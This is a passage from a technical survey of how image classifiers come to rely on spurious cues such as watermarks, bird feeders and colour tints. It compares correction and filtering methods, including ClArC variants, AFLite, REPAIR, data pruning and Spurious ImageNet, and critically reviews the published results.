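Anders and colleagues tried this on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the backdoor version, they added a gray patch of 3 by 3 pixels to 10% of all images and relabeled those images "airplane". In the other version, they added the same patch to 25% of the airplane images and left the labels alone, so that the patch resembled a naturally occurring artifact. The outlier score identified the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its AUC for the artifact was barely above 0.5.

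The difference arises because the method detects images that don't belong in their class. A frog with a patch and the label "airplane" stands out because the rest of the image shows a frog. Images with natural artifacts usually do belong in their class, so they are harder to detect, as an airplane with a patch would be. The network also relies less on the patch in that case, because it can recognize the airplane without it.

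However, Anders and colleagues report the networks' accuracy only on images without the patch, so it is unclear how much the second network relied on the patch. If that network had hardly learned the patch, no method that examines the network could have found it. They also did not run SpRAy on the same images, so the comparison shows that outlier detection can fail but not that SpRAy would have succeeded.

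### Adding the artifact to all classes

Anders and colleagues advise against deleting the affected images because deletion also removes valid content and retraining takes a lot of computation. They did not test deletion. They propose Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which keeps the images and tries to make the artifact useless for telling classes apart.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, resembles the random watermarks of Li and colleagues but copies one particular artifact. Anders and colleagues cut the artifact out of an affected image and blended it into a random share of the training images from all classes. They then fine-tuned the existing network on these images.

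They tested this on VGG-16 with 100 of ImageNet's classes. For each artifact, they fine-tuned two networks for 10 epochs (passes through the data), one with the artifact added and one on unchanged images as a baseline. They measured accuracy on the validation images, first unchanged and then with the artifact pasted onto every image. The table shows accuracy on the images with the artifact.

| Class | Artifact | Effect of A-ClArC compared with the baseline |
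|---|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the center | Clear gain |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of puzzle pieces | Clear gain, to about 50% accuracy |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Slight gain |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the bottom left corner | Very slight gain at best |
| Carton | Small company watermark in the bottom right corner | No visible gain |
| Stole | Rounded corners of the picture | No visible gain |

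In the last three cases, A-ClArC had little to repair, because pasting the artifact onto every image hardly harmed even the baseline. The garbage-truck result surprised Anders and colleagues, since the heatmaps had clearly highlighted that watermark. A-ClArC reduced the highlighting but made almost no difference to the predictions. Heatmaps can therefore suggest which cues to test, but only testing can establish whether the network depends on them.

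The large gain for the jigsaw puzzles is harder to interpret. The outlines look like a digital template laid over ordinary photographs, which would make them an artifact. But interlocking pieces also define a jigsaw puzzle, and Anders and colleagues note that in many images the outlines are the only sign of the class. In a related experiment, they count it as a success that the network focused less on the outlines on a picture of a panda and more on the panda's head, even though the head is no evidence of a puzzle. By the definitions used here, the network may have unlearned a core feature along with the artifact.

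The carton result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, but Anders and colleagues used an easier test. They trained and tested with the same characters, while the text in ImageNet-W differed from any text in the training images.

### Why accuracy may fall when a shortcut disappears

None of the fine-tuned networks visibly lost accuracy on the ordinary validation images. This is reassuring about the other classes but is weak evidence about the class with the artifact, because each class supplies only 50 of the 5,000 validation images in this experiment. A network that failed on half of one class's images would lose just 0.5 percentage points overall.

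As with the invented watermark, a network that stops using an artifact should do slightly worse on validation images that contain it, but a network that fine-tuning had only damaged would also score lower. In the digit experiment, Anders and colleagues could also test on digits without the artifact. Including the colored digits in the test set raised the original network's accuracy by only about 0.02%, a change that would be too small to notice on ImageNet.

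For this reason they rely more on the images with pasted artifacts, and they compare heatmaps from before and after neutralization to see whether the network has stopped using the artifact. With the Chinese characters on cartons, ordinary accuracy should not fall for this reason, since none of the cartons in the validation set has them.

### Projecting the artifact out of the features

The second method, P-ClArC, doesn't require further training. It finds a direction in the network's internal features that represents the artifact, then sets the features of every image to the same position along it. Like Bykov and colleagues' removal of text-sensitive features, it changes the network and leaves the training images unchanged.

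To find the direction, Anders and colleagues take images of one class with and without the artifact and train a linear classifier to tell them apart by their features at a chosen layer. Both sets must come from the same class, or the classifier could separate them by the object. The vector $v$, of length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary that the classifier draws. An extra layer in the network then replaces the features $x$ of every image with

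$$h(x) = (I - vv^T)x + vv^T z$$

where $z$ is the average of the features over the images without the artifact. The first term removes whatever $x$ contains along $v$, and the second puts back the amount that is typical of a clean image.

Suppose the first of two features responds to boxes and the second to text. If $v = (0, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0.5)$, a watermarked carton with features $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 0.5)$, which removes the text signal and leaves the box signal unchanged. A clean carton at $(4, 0.5)$ does not change.

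Suppose the classifier finds the slightly wrong direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The watermarked carton becomes $(0.96, 1.28)$, which removes most of the evidence for a box and leaves some of the text. The clean carton also moves, to $(3.28, -0.46)$. P-ClArC is therefore harmless only if the direction is accurate and everything else the network needs is perpendicular to it.

A-ClArC can also work on internal features. It uses the same formula, with $z$ as the average over images that do have the artifact, and then fine-tunes the later layers. It can therefore add artifacts such as a mannequin head, which can't simply be pasted into images because its shape and position vary. In these experiments, simple artifacts were easiest to unlearn at the input and complex ones at deeper layers.

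On ImageNet, P-ClArC barely changed the results for clean images. To test it on artifacts, Anders and colleagues added the direction $v$ to the features of all images. Adding the mannequin-head direction at an intermediate layer lowered the average normalized score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. With P-ClArC, the scores were 0.87 and 0.11.

These numbers are weak evidence because the test is circular. Adding $v$ and then removing everything along $v$ restores the original features almost by definition, whether or not $v$ represents a mannequin head. Anders and colleagues recognize this and use heatmaps to check what $v$ represents. For a colored pattern in the class "ocarina" (a small wind instrument), A-ClArC did very well on the same kind of test, but the heatmaps showed that the network still used part of the pattern. In the class "stole",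 no classifier could learn the rounded corners separately from the garment, because all the pictures that had them showed the same person in the same blue stole.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate such directions are. They made pairs of images that differed only in the artifact and computed the cosine similarity between $v$ and the actual change in the features. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions agree and 0 if they are perpendicular.

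| Artifact | How the direction was estimated | From existing images | From matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box in computer-generated pictures of birds | Linear classifier | 0.042 | 0.101 |
| Green box in computer-generated pictures of birds | Covariance of features and artifact | 0.563 | 0.824 |
| Light reflection in photographs of skin | Linear classifier | 0.328 | 0.343 |
| Light reflection in photographs of skin | Covariance of features and artifact | 0.469 | 0.617 |

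The linear classifier, the method Anders and colleagues used, did poorly on both artifacts. A classifier can separate two sets of images well even if its direction doesn't point from one set to the other, for instance because it uses some features only to cancel out noise. The covariance method measures how each feature changes, on average, when the artifact is present. It was much more accurate, particularly with matched pairs, but still far from perfect for the reflections. These measurements come from another network, ResNet-18, so the ImageNet directions may have been more or less accurate.

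### Features that several classes share

Removing even a perfectly accurate direction could cause harm, because one class's artifact may be another's core feature. Achtibat and colleagues found such a case in a version of VGG-16. In a watermarked image of a safe, they traced the watermark's contribution to a small set of filters, units that each detect a particular pattern anywhere in an image. Switching off the 20 most relevant filters changed the network's confidence, but it could still recognize the safe.

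They then started from one of these filters, number 361, and searched for images in which it contributed most to the correct class. Many of these images had similar watermarks, and their classes included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". This search found the marked images themselves, whereas Bykov and colleagues had to infer contaminated classes from the networks' scores. The marks are faint, which may explain why the people who checked the labels missed them.

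The same filter also detected puma whiskers and the threads of spider webs, so deleting it, or projecting out its direction for all classes, could make pumas and spider webs harder to recognize. This is less of a problem for A-ClArC when it pastes the watermark onto images, because fine-tuning can teach the later layers to distinguish a whisker from a pen stroke.

Bareeva and colleagues propose R-ClArC, a version of P-ClArC that applies the correction only if the network's initial prediction is a class known to have the artifact, or if a separate detector finds the artifact in the image. The correction would then leave a puma's whiskers alone unless the network classified the puma as a safe or the detector mistook the whiskers for text. They report that this reduced the damage to other images while keeping reliance on the artifacts low. They tested it on the bird pictures and a collection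 of skin photographs, both with far fewer classes than ImageNet.

### A replication on small datasets

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests SpRAy and several of its successors under harder conditions. It uses five image collections with two classes each, and most versions have only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, the cue agrees with the label in 98% of the images, so the two groups where cue and label disagree have eight training images each.

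SpRAy worked reliably only on artificial pictures of a colored square, where the cue was the brightness of the background. On celebrity portraits, the task was to recognize smiles and the cue was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy put 30 portraits into the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. When the cue was gender, it produced no usable groups. In one set of tissue images, the researchers were looking for a difference in color, but SpRAy instead picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, which would be a useful discovery in practice.

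Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to outline the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they wanted to find, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results. The small groups probably explain part of the difficulty, because SpRAy has far more examples to cluster when a watermark appears on 42% of a class than when a group contains only eight images.

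The replication compares P-ClArC with two newer methods. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with an added penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\right)^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $a$ is the internal features, $f(a)$ is the score computed from them, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The term in parentheses measures how much the score would change if the features moved slightly along $v$, and penalizing it trains the network to ignore that direction. One can switch off the penalty for classes such as pumas, where the feature is legitimate.

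The other method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), changes the training data and works without prior knowledge of the cue. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A person, or a stand-in for one, then judges whether the object itself has changed. If a face still isn't smiling but the network now predicts "smiling", the edit must have changed a spurious cue. The edited image is added to the training set with its original label and helps fill groups that had almost no images.

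The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, in percent. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require labels for which images have the cue, and the researchers tried both methods with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy.

| Task and cue | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true / SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true / SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
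| Smile; opacity of a watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's color tint (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

For the watermark, the case closest to the cartons, P-ClArC gained about 14 points with either set of labels. RR-ClArC gained 17 points with the true labels but only 6 with SpRAy's. Some methods did better with the less accurate labels, which suggests that chance strongly affected the results. The researchers chose settings on validation sets that often had only two images in the smallest group.

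CFKD came first in six of the nine comparisons that used true labels, although it did not help with the asymmetric tissue images. It also had an advantage that would take a lot of work to reproduce in practice, because a second network, trained on balanced data without the shortcut, replaced the human judge and assessed four edits of every image. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The method would be difficult to use on ImageNet because each set of edits covers a change from one class to one other, and 1,000 classes form 999,000 such ordered pairs.

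## Deleting the most predictable images: AFLite

AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) deletes the examples whose labels are easiest to predict, on the assumption that many of them are easy because of a spurious cue. Unlike most of the methods so far, it doesn't require someone to have already found the cue. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WINOGRANDE* to make a set of sentence puzzles harder. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then applied it to ImageNet and several text datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

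### How AFLite chooses images

For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues first trained the network EfficientNet-B7 from scratch on 20% of the training images. They ran the other 80% through this network and stored the 2,560 features it computed for each image. The first 20% played no further part. The filtering then went in rounds:

1. Draw about 32,700 of the remaining images at random (some 33 per class) and train a linear classifier to predict their labels from the stored features.
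2. Use this classifier to predict the labels of all the other remaining images.
3. Repeat this with 64 random draws, and give each image a score: the share of predictions that were right, counting only classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. Delete the 33,600 images with the highest scores and start the next round.

Each round takes little compute because the features never change and only the linear classifiers need training. Filtering stopped when 40% of ImageNet was left, which takes about 15 rounds. However, the paper's appendix gives a target of 640,000 images, half of ImageNet, which would take about 11 rounds.

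The score in step 3 is the *predictability score*. If $n_i$ classifiers made a prediction for image $i$ without having trained on it, and $c_i$ of them were right, then

$$p(i) = \frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

The average score over the remaining images $S$ is their *representation bias*:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} p(i)$$

This is the expected accuracy of a linear classifier on images it has not trained on. The ideal subset of a given size would have the lowest $R$, but there are too many subsets to search, so AFLite deletes the highest-scoring images in rounds. Despite its name, representation bias does not distinguish spurious cues from core features, so it is also high for a set of flawless photographs whose objects are easy to recognize.

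In an example with invented numbers, a class has eight pictures of goldfinches, each with four predictions, and AFLite deletes two pictures per round until four are left.

| Images | What they show | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Whole bird at a feeder | 4/4 | Deleted |
| C, D | Partly hidden bird at a feeder | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| E, F | Whole bird in a tree | 2/4 | 3/4 |
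| G, H | Blurred bird in flight | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The representation bias is 62.5% in the first round. After AFLite deletes A and B, the new classifiers train on fewer feeders, so they do worse on C and D and better on the birds in trees. The bias falls to 42%, and AFLite deletes E and F next. Deleting four images in a single pass would have removed A to D, which contain all the feeders. Deleting two images per round leaves the feeders in C and D, which no longer help the classifiers much, but it also removes two clear pictures of the bird without a feeder.

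### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

ImageNet-A, the collection of very hard, unfamiliar images, is the main test of whether filtering helps image classifiers. The table gives accuracy for two sizes of EfficientNet.

| Training images | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Random 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| 40% left by AFLite | 7.2% | 10.4% |

On ImageNet-A, both networks were more accurate when trained on the filtered data than on a random subset of the same size, but much less accurate than when trained on all of ImageNet. Filtering the full training set halved EfficientNet-B7's accuracy. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that networks trained on filtered data generalize better, but on ImageNet-A this holds only when the training sets being compared are the same size.

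Part of the loss may come from shorter training rather than from having fewer images. Every network went through its training set 350 times, so the networks trained on 40% of the images took 40% as many training steps. A fairer comparison would have kept the number of steps the same.

The gain over the random subset is small, and the paper gives a single figure for each case, so it is hard to know how much the gain would change with another training run. ImageNet-A also does not isolate any particular cue, so the gain could come from less reliance on shortcuts or from training on more unusual pictures.

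### The fall from 84.4% to 63.5%

AFLite is also meant to make benchmarks harder. In the paper's best-known ImageNet result, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy falls from 84.4% to 63.5%. The 84.4% is for a network trained on all the data and tested on the standard validation set, while the 63.5% is for a separate network trained on the filtered data and tested on a validation set that AFLite had also filtered.

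| Network | Full training set, standard validation set | Random 40%, validation set not stated | Filtered 40%, filtered validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

The 20.9-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much cleaning lowers ordinary accuracy. Measuring that would require testing the network trained on filtered data on the standard validation set. If the figures for the random 40% come from the standard set, removing 60% of the images at random lowers EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 5.6 points, but the effect of removing the easiest images is still unknown.

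Le Bras and colleagues take the drop as a sign that image classification was far from solved. But deleting the questions that most test-takers answer correctly makes any test harder, whether or not those questions were flawed.

Filtering a test set can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language test sets with AFLite, using features from 18 language models in turn. On one set, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model's features. The models' ranking changed with the choice of features, and nearly every model fell several places when the features came from its own pretrained version.

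The ImageNet results show no such penalty for EfficientNet-B7, which supplied the features. It stayed in first place and lost fewer points than the other seven networks. The four ResNets lost between 27 and 32 points. However, these networks also trained on the filtered images, whereas Phang and colleagues filtered only the test sets for the models they compared, so the ImageNet results don't directly test the same effect.

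### Better results on artificial data and text

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which cue it should remove. They arranged two classes of points in concentric circles, so that no straight line could separate them. They then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class, and the rest random noise. A linear classifier could therefore tell the classes apart only by using the extra features.

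When the classes were furthest apart, filtering lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, close to guessing. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had removed most of the shortcut and left the real task solvable, though the flexible classifier lost up to 13 percentage points when the classes were closer together.

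This worked on the artificial data because only the planted cue was easy for a linear classifier to use, but ImageNet lacks this property. EfficientNet's last layer is linear, and training shapes the features before it so that this layer can recognize the object. A linear classifier can therefore use core features as readily as spurious ones, and AFLite cannot determine which of them made an image predictable.

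The results on text are also stronger than those on ImageNet. The task in the SNLI dataset is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many examples contain telltale words that often let a model guess the answer without reading the first sentence. Le Bras and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa separately on all 550,000 examples, on 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on a random 182,000. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on overlapping words.

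| Type of misleading pair in HANS | All examples | Random third | Third kept by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in both sentences | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Second sentence is a run of words from the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Here filtering beat even the full training set, which never happened on ImageNet-A. The differences on other language tests were smaller, and the full set sometimes did better. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models can lose examples with less harm because they learn from large amounts of text before they see SNLI. The researchers knew of no equally strong pretrained features for images, and ImageNet has far more classes than SNLI.

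### Biased images or merely clear ones

The main objection to AFLite is that an image can be predictable because it is a good picture of its object. The score records whether the classifiers were right but not why. A carton with a factory watermark and a plain cardboard box photographed from the front would probably both score high.

Le Bras and colleagues show examples from ImageNet's monarch butterfly and chickadee classes. The deleted images look much alike, while the kept ones are more varied and include a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. This variety may well help a classifier cope with unfamiliar images. But a cocoon is a poor example of the core features, because it doesn't show the wings by which people recognize a monarch. Le Bras and colleagues also don't identify a spurious cue that the deleted butterfly images share.

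Deleted examples can reveal a real shortcut, as they did in *WINOGRANDE*. In each of its puzzles, the solver must decide which of two things a sentence refers to. In one deleted example, a monkey loves to play with balls and ignores blocks because it finds them "exciting". The positive word matches the thing the monkey likes, and Sakaguchi and colleagues found the same pattern in other deleted puzzles. It would be useful to inspect the images deleted from ImageNet in a similar way, which could be done with SpRAy or another tool that groups images by the cue.

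Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after a stricter filtering that kept 92,000 training examples. It should have stayed about the same if AFLite had deleted only examples with shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove "genuinely easy examples" along with the biased ones, and suggest that future methods try to keep human accuracy constant.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell much further, from 92.6% to 62.6%. AFLite chose which examples to delete by how easy they were for RoBERTa's own features, so this drop alone doesn't prove that they contained shortcuts. A version of RoBERTa given only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. This is better evidence, and it shows that filtering weakened a known shortcut. AFLite probably removed some biased examples and some that were merely clear.

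Phang and colleagues found a related problem with labels in SNLI and a similar dataset, where five people had labeled each test example. Annotators agreed strongly on the examples that AFLite deleted in its first round and less on those it kept, especially when the features came from a strong model. The remaining examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. On ImageNet, the same tendency would preserve mislabeled images, because classifiers rarely predict a wrong label. No comparable count exists for the filtered ImageNet, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

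### REPAIR and the choice of features

An earlier method avoids part of the problem by asking whether an image is easy to classify from one particular kind of information. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, also use the term representation bias, but define it as

$$B = 1 - \frac{R^*}{H(Y)}$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach from the chosen features, and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. A bias of 0 means the features give no information about the label, and 1 means they determine it. With two equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is about 0.69, so a loss of 0.17 corresponds to a bias of about 0.75.

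REPAIR gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1. It alternates between training a classifier to predict the labels from the chosen features and shifting weight toward the examples the classifier gets wrong, until both converge. One can then keep the examples with the largest weights or sample examples using the weights as probabilities. Le Bras and colleagues point out that REPAIR measures difficulty by the loss on examples the classifier is training on, whereas AFLite uses only held-out predictions.

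Li and Vasconcelos tested REPAIR on images of handwritten digits, giving each digit its own typical color. A network trained on the most strongly colored version did little better than chance on the original gray images. Selecting training images by REPAIR's weights made color less informative and raised accuracy on the gray images, while keeping a random half had neither effect.

They also tried REPAIR on videos of human actions, where a single frame often gives the action away (a pool table suggests billiards). They trained a network on one video collection and tested it on twelve actions in another. Average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the right videos first, rose slightly, from 61.5% with all the training videos to 63.2% with only the quarter that were hardest to recognize from single frames.

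These results are probably better because Li and Vasconcelos chose features that captured the unwanted cue. Color is not part of what makes a digit a 3, so a digit that is easy to recognize by color is a reasonable candidate for removal. AFLite's features, by contrast, come from a network trained on the whole task. REPAIR's precision requires someone to know which information is unwanted.

### When deleting easy images costs accuracy

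AFLite resembles data pruning, which deletes training examples to save time and computation. Many pruning methods also delete the easiest examples first, so their results suggest how such deletion affects ordinary accuracy. A common measure of difficulty is EL2N, the distance early in training between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes and the first one correct, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.14 and one of (0.2, 0.8) scores 1.13.

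*UNSEEN* (2025) compares nine pruning methods with random deletion on ImageNet-1k. The table shows accuracy for four of them.

| Method | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Least Confidence | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| EL2N | 72.7% | 69.6% | 62.8% |
| AUM | 73.0% | 67.5% | 44.6% |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | 70.3% | 66.4% | 60.7% |

Five of the nine methods beat random deletion when they removed 30% of the images, one did at 50%, and none did at 70%. AUM was the best at 30% and by far the worst at 70%. It is designed to detect mislabeled examples, so heavy pruning with it may have left a large share of wrong labels. AFLite removed between 50% and 60% of ImageNet, a range where most of these methods do worse than random deletion. AFLite could affect ordinary accuracy differently, since it recalculates the scores after every round.

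Other comparisons are more favorable to pruning. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that Dynamic Uncertainty can remove 25% of ImageNet-1k without loss, and that a method called InfoMax can remove 35%. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, found that Dynamic Uncertainty did worse than random deletion only when it removed more than half of the images. The threshold evidently depends on how the networks are trained, but all these results favor modest deletion.

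Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out mathematically when such deletion should help a linear classifier. Keeping the hardest examples is best when data are plentiful and both the labels and the measure of difficulty are accurate. If the labels are poor but the measure is accurate, keeping the easiest is better. Using all the data was best in three of the four situations they simulated. They also tested the idea on ImageNet with labels assigned by a network instead of by people. Keeping easy images worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

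*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves a more extreme result, that a linear classifier trained with squared error can do best when trained on a tiny fraction of its data. With $P$ examples and $N$ features, where $P$ is much larger than $N$, the error normally shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{N/P}$. Keeping only the $2N$ hardest examples makes it shrink in proportion to $N/P$. For 40 features and 4,000 examples, $\sqrt{N/P}$ is 0.1 and $N/P$ is 0.01, and only 80 examples are kept.

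The proof assumes perfect labels, a perfect measure of difficulty and training data with no spurious cue. In this theory, a hard example lies close to the true boundary between the classes. In ImageNet, an image may be hard because it lacks the usual cue, shows the object badly or has the wrong label.

Deleting the easiest examples can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, deleted the easiest examples first and could remove about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy when the labels were clean. When they gave many examples random labels, the same procedure made accuracy collapse, because the mislabeled examples looked hard and stayed in. Deleting the hardest examples first worked better on this mislabeled data.

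### Effects on known shortcuts

None of these accuracy figures show whether a network relies less on a spurious cue. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured that more directly in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, using ten datasets with known cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 40% of the data, with difficulty measured by EL2N. The last column gives results for a random selection that balanced the groups as far as possible, which requires knowing the cue.

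| Dataset and cue | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; color | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds; background | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift photographs; background | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA hair color; gender | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

On the first three datasets, keeping the hardest images clearly helped. The easiest images mostly show the cue with its usual class, so deleting them weakens the correlation, as AFLite intended. On CelebA, however, keeping the easiest images worked better than keeping the hardest, so one cannot assume without checking that hard images are the useful ones.

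On Waterbirds, the hardest images beat a random selection only when the subset was larger than about 10% of the data, and on MetaShift only above 40%. Very small subsets of hard images had the weakest correlations but still gave poor worst-group accuracy. Even when Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the groups, choosing the hardest images within each group did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. In some of the smallest subsets, leaving out the hardest 3% improved the results, presumably because these included mislabeled or very odd images.

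Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, try to keep unusual images without simply keeping the hardest. They use a network that breaks each image down into visual concepts, such as a branch or a bird feeder, and choose a subset $S$ that makes this sum large:

$$F(S) = \sum_{c} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\Big)$$

Here $x_i[c]$ is how strongly concept $c$ appears in image $i$. If every appearance has strength 1, the first image with a concept adds 0.69 to the sum and the tenth adds only 0.10, so rare concepts add more. The full method also gives credit for concepts that appear in similar images, to avoid filling the subset with outliers.

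With 10% of Waterbirds, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 52.3% for a random subset and 31.0% for the hardest images as ranked by EL2N. But none of the eleven selection methods compared, at any subset size from 10% to 70%, matched the 80.1% the same network reached when trained on all the images.

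## Spurious objects that accompany a whole class

Some spurious cues are real objects that people often photograph together with the labeled one. Many pictures of hummingbirds contain a bird feeder, for example, because feeders attract hummingbirds. A classifier that relies on the feeder may predict "hummingbird" when the bird is absent. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues and collected real photographs to test how strongly classifiers depend on them.

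### Searching every class

They looked for *harmful* spurious features, meaning cues that can make a network predict the class even when the object is absent. They started from a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it. Adversarial training lowers accuracy but makes the network's features easier to interpret. Changing an image to strengthen one of these features usually produces something recognizable instead of noise.

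The network's last layer multiplies each of 2,048 features by a weight for class $k$ and adds up the products, plus a constant, to get the score for that class. Let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of products for image $x$. Neuhaus and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these lists, using only the training images of class $k$. This gives perpendicular directions $v_l$ of length 1, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

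$$\alpha_l(x) = t_l \cdot v_l^T\big(\psi_k(x) - m_k\big)$$

Here $m_k$ is the average of the lists over the class and $t_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The contributions sum to the difference between the image's score and the class average.

In an invented example with two products instead of 2,048, the class average is $(2, 1)$ and an image has $(3, 2)$, so its score is 2 above average. The directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ contribute 1.96 and 0.04 of that difference. If the first direction responds to feeders, the feeder accounts for almost all of the difference.

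For each class, the researchers took the 128 directions with the most variance. For each direction, they started from a plain gray image and changed it to raise $\alpha_l$, then kept the ten images that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine learning researcher compared each of these with the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$ and their heatmaps. A direction counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps highlighted it.

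Reviewing the directions took the researcher about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 directions as spurious, and 322 of them, across 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them. For hummingbirds, one of these directions corresponds to the feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%.

The earlier *Salient ImageNet*, which Singla and colleagues extended to all classes, examined individual features of a similar network, ranked by their average contribution to the class score. Its crowd workers judged 630 features spurious, almost twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found, but these features did not have to trigger the class on their own.

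The earlier search also missed the feeder, because the top five features for "hummingbird" responded to much the same images. In the class "groom", four of the five features picked out nearly identical images, yet the workers voted three of the four spurious and one core. Principal components overlap less because they must be perpendicular.

### Photographs of the cue without the object

To test the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 images for each of 100 classes, all showing the cue but not the object. They sorted the nine million images in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and considered only those that at least two of four ImageNet classifiers assigned to the class. Two people had to agree that each included image showed the cue and not the object.

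Classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for feeders, "freight car" for graffiti and "flagpole" for US flags. ImageNet's validation set is unlikely to reveal such errors, since ImageNet-1k has no class for feeders or graffiti. Some pictures showed bees on a feeder, and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is a class. The validation set can reveal errors caused by water jets, because the jets appear with both fireboats and fountains. They are more common in the fireboat images, so classifiers mistake many fountains with jets for fireboats.

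The spurious score for a class is an AUC:

$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x) > p_k(s)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a random validation image of class $k$, $s$ is a random photograph of the cue alone, and $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. A network that recognizes the object should score 1, and lower scores mean more reliance on the cue. The table gives the average over the 100 classes.

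| Network | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
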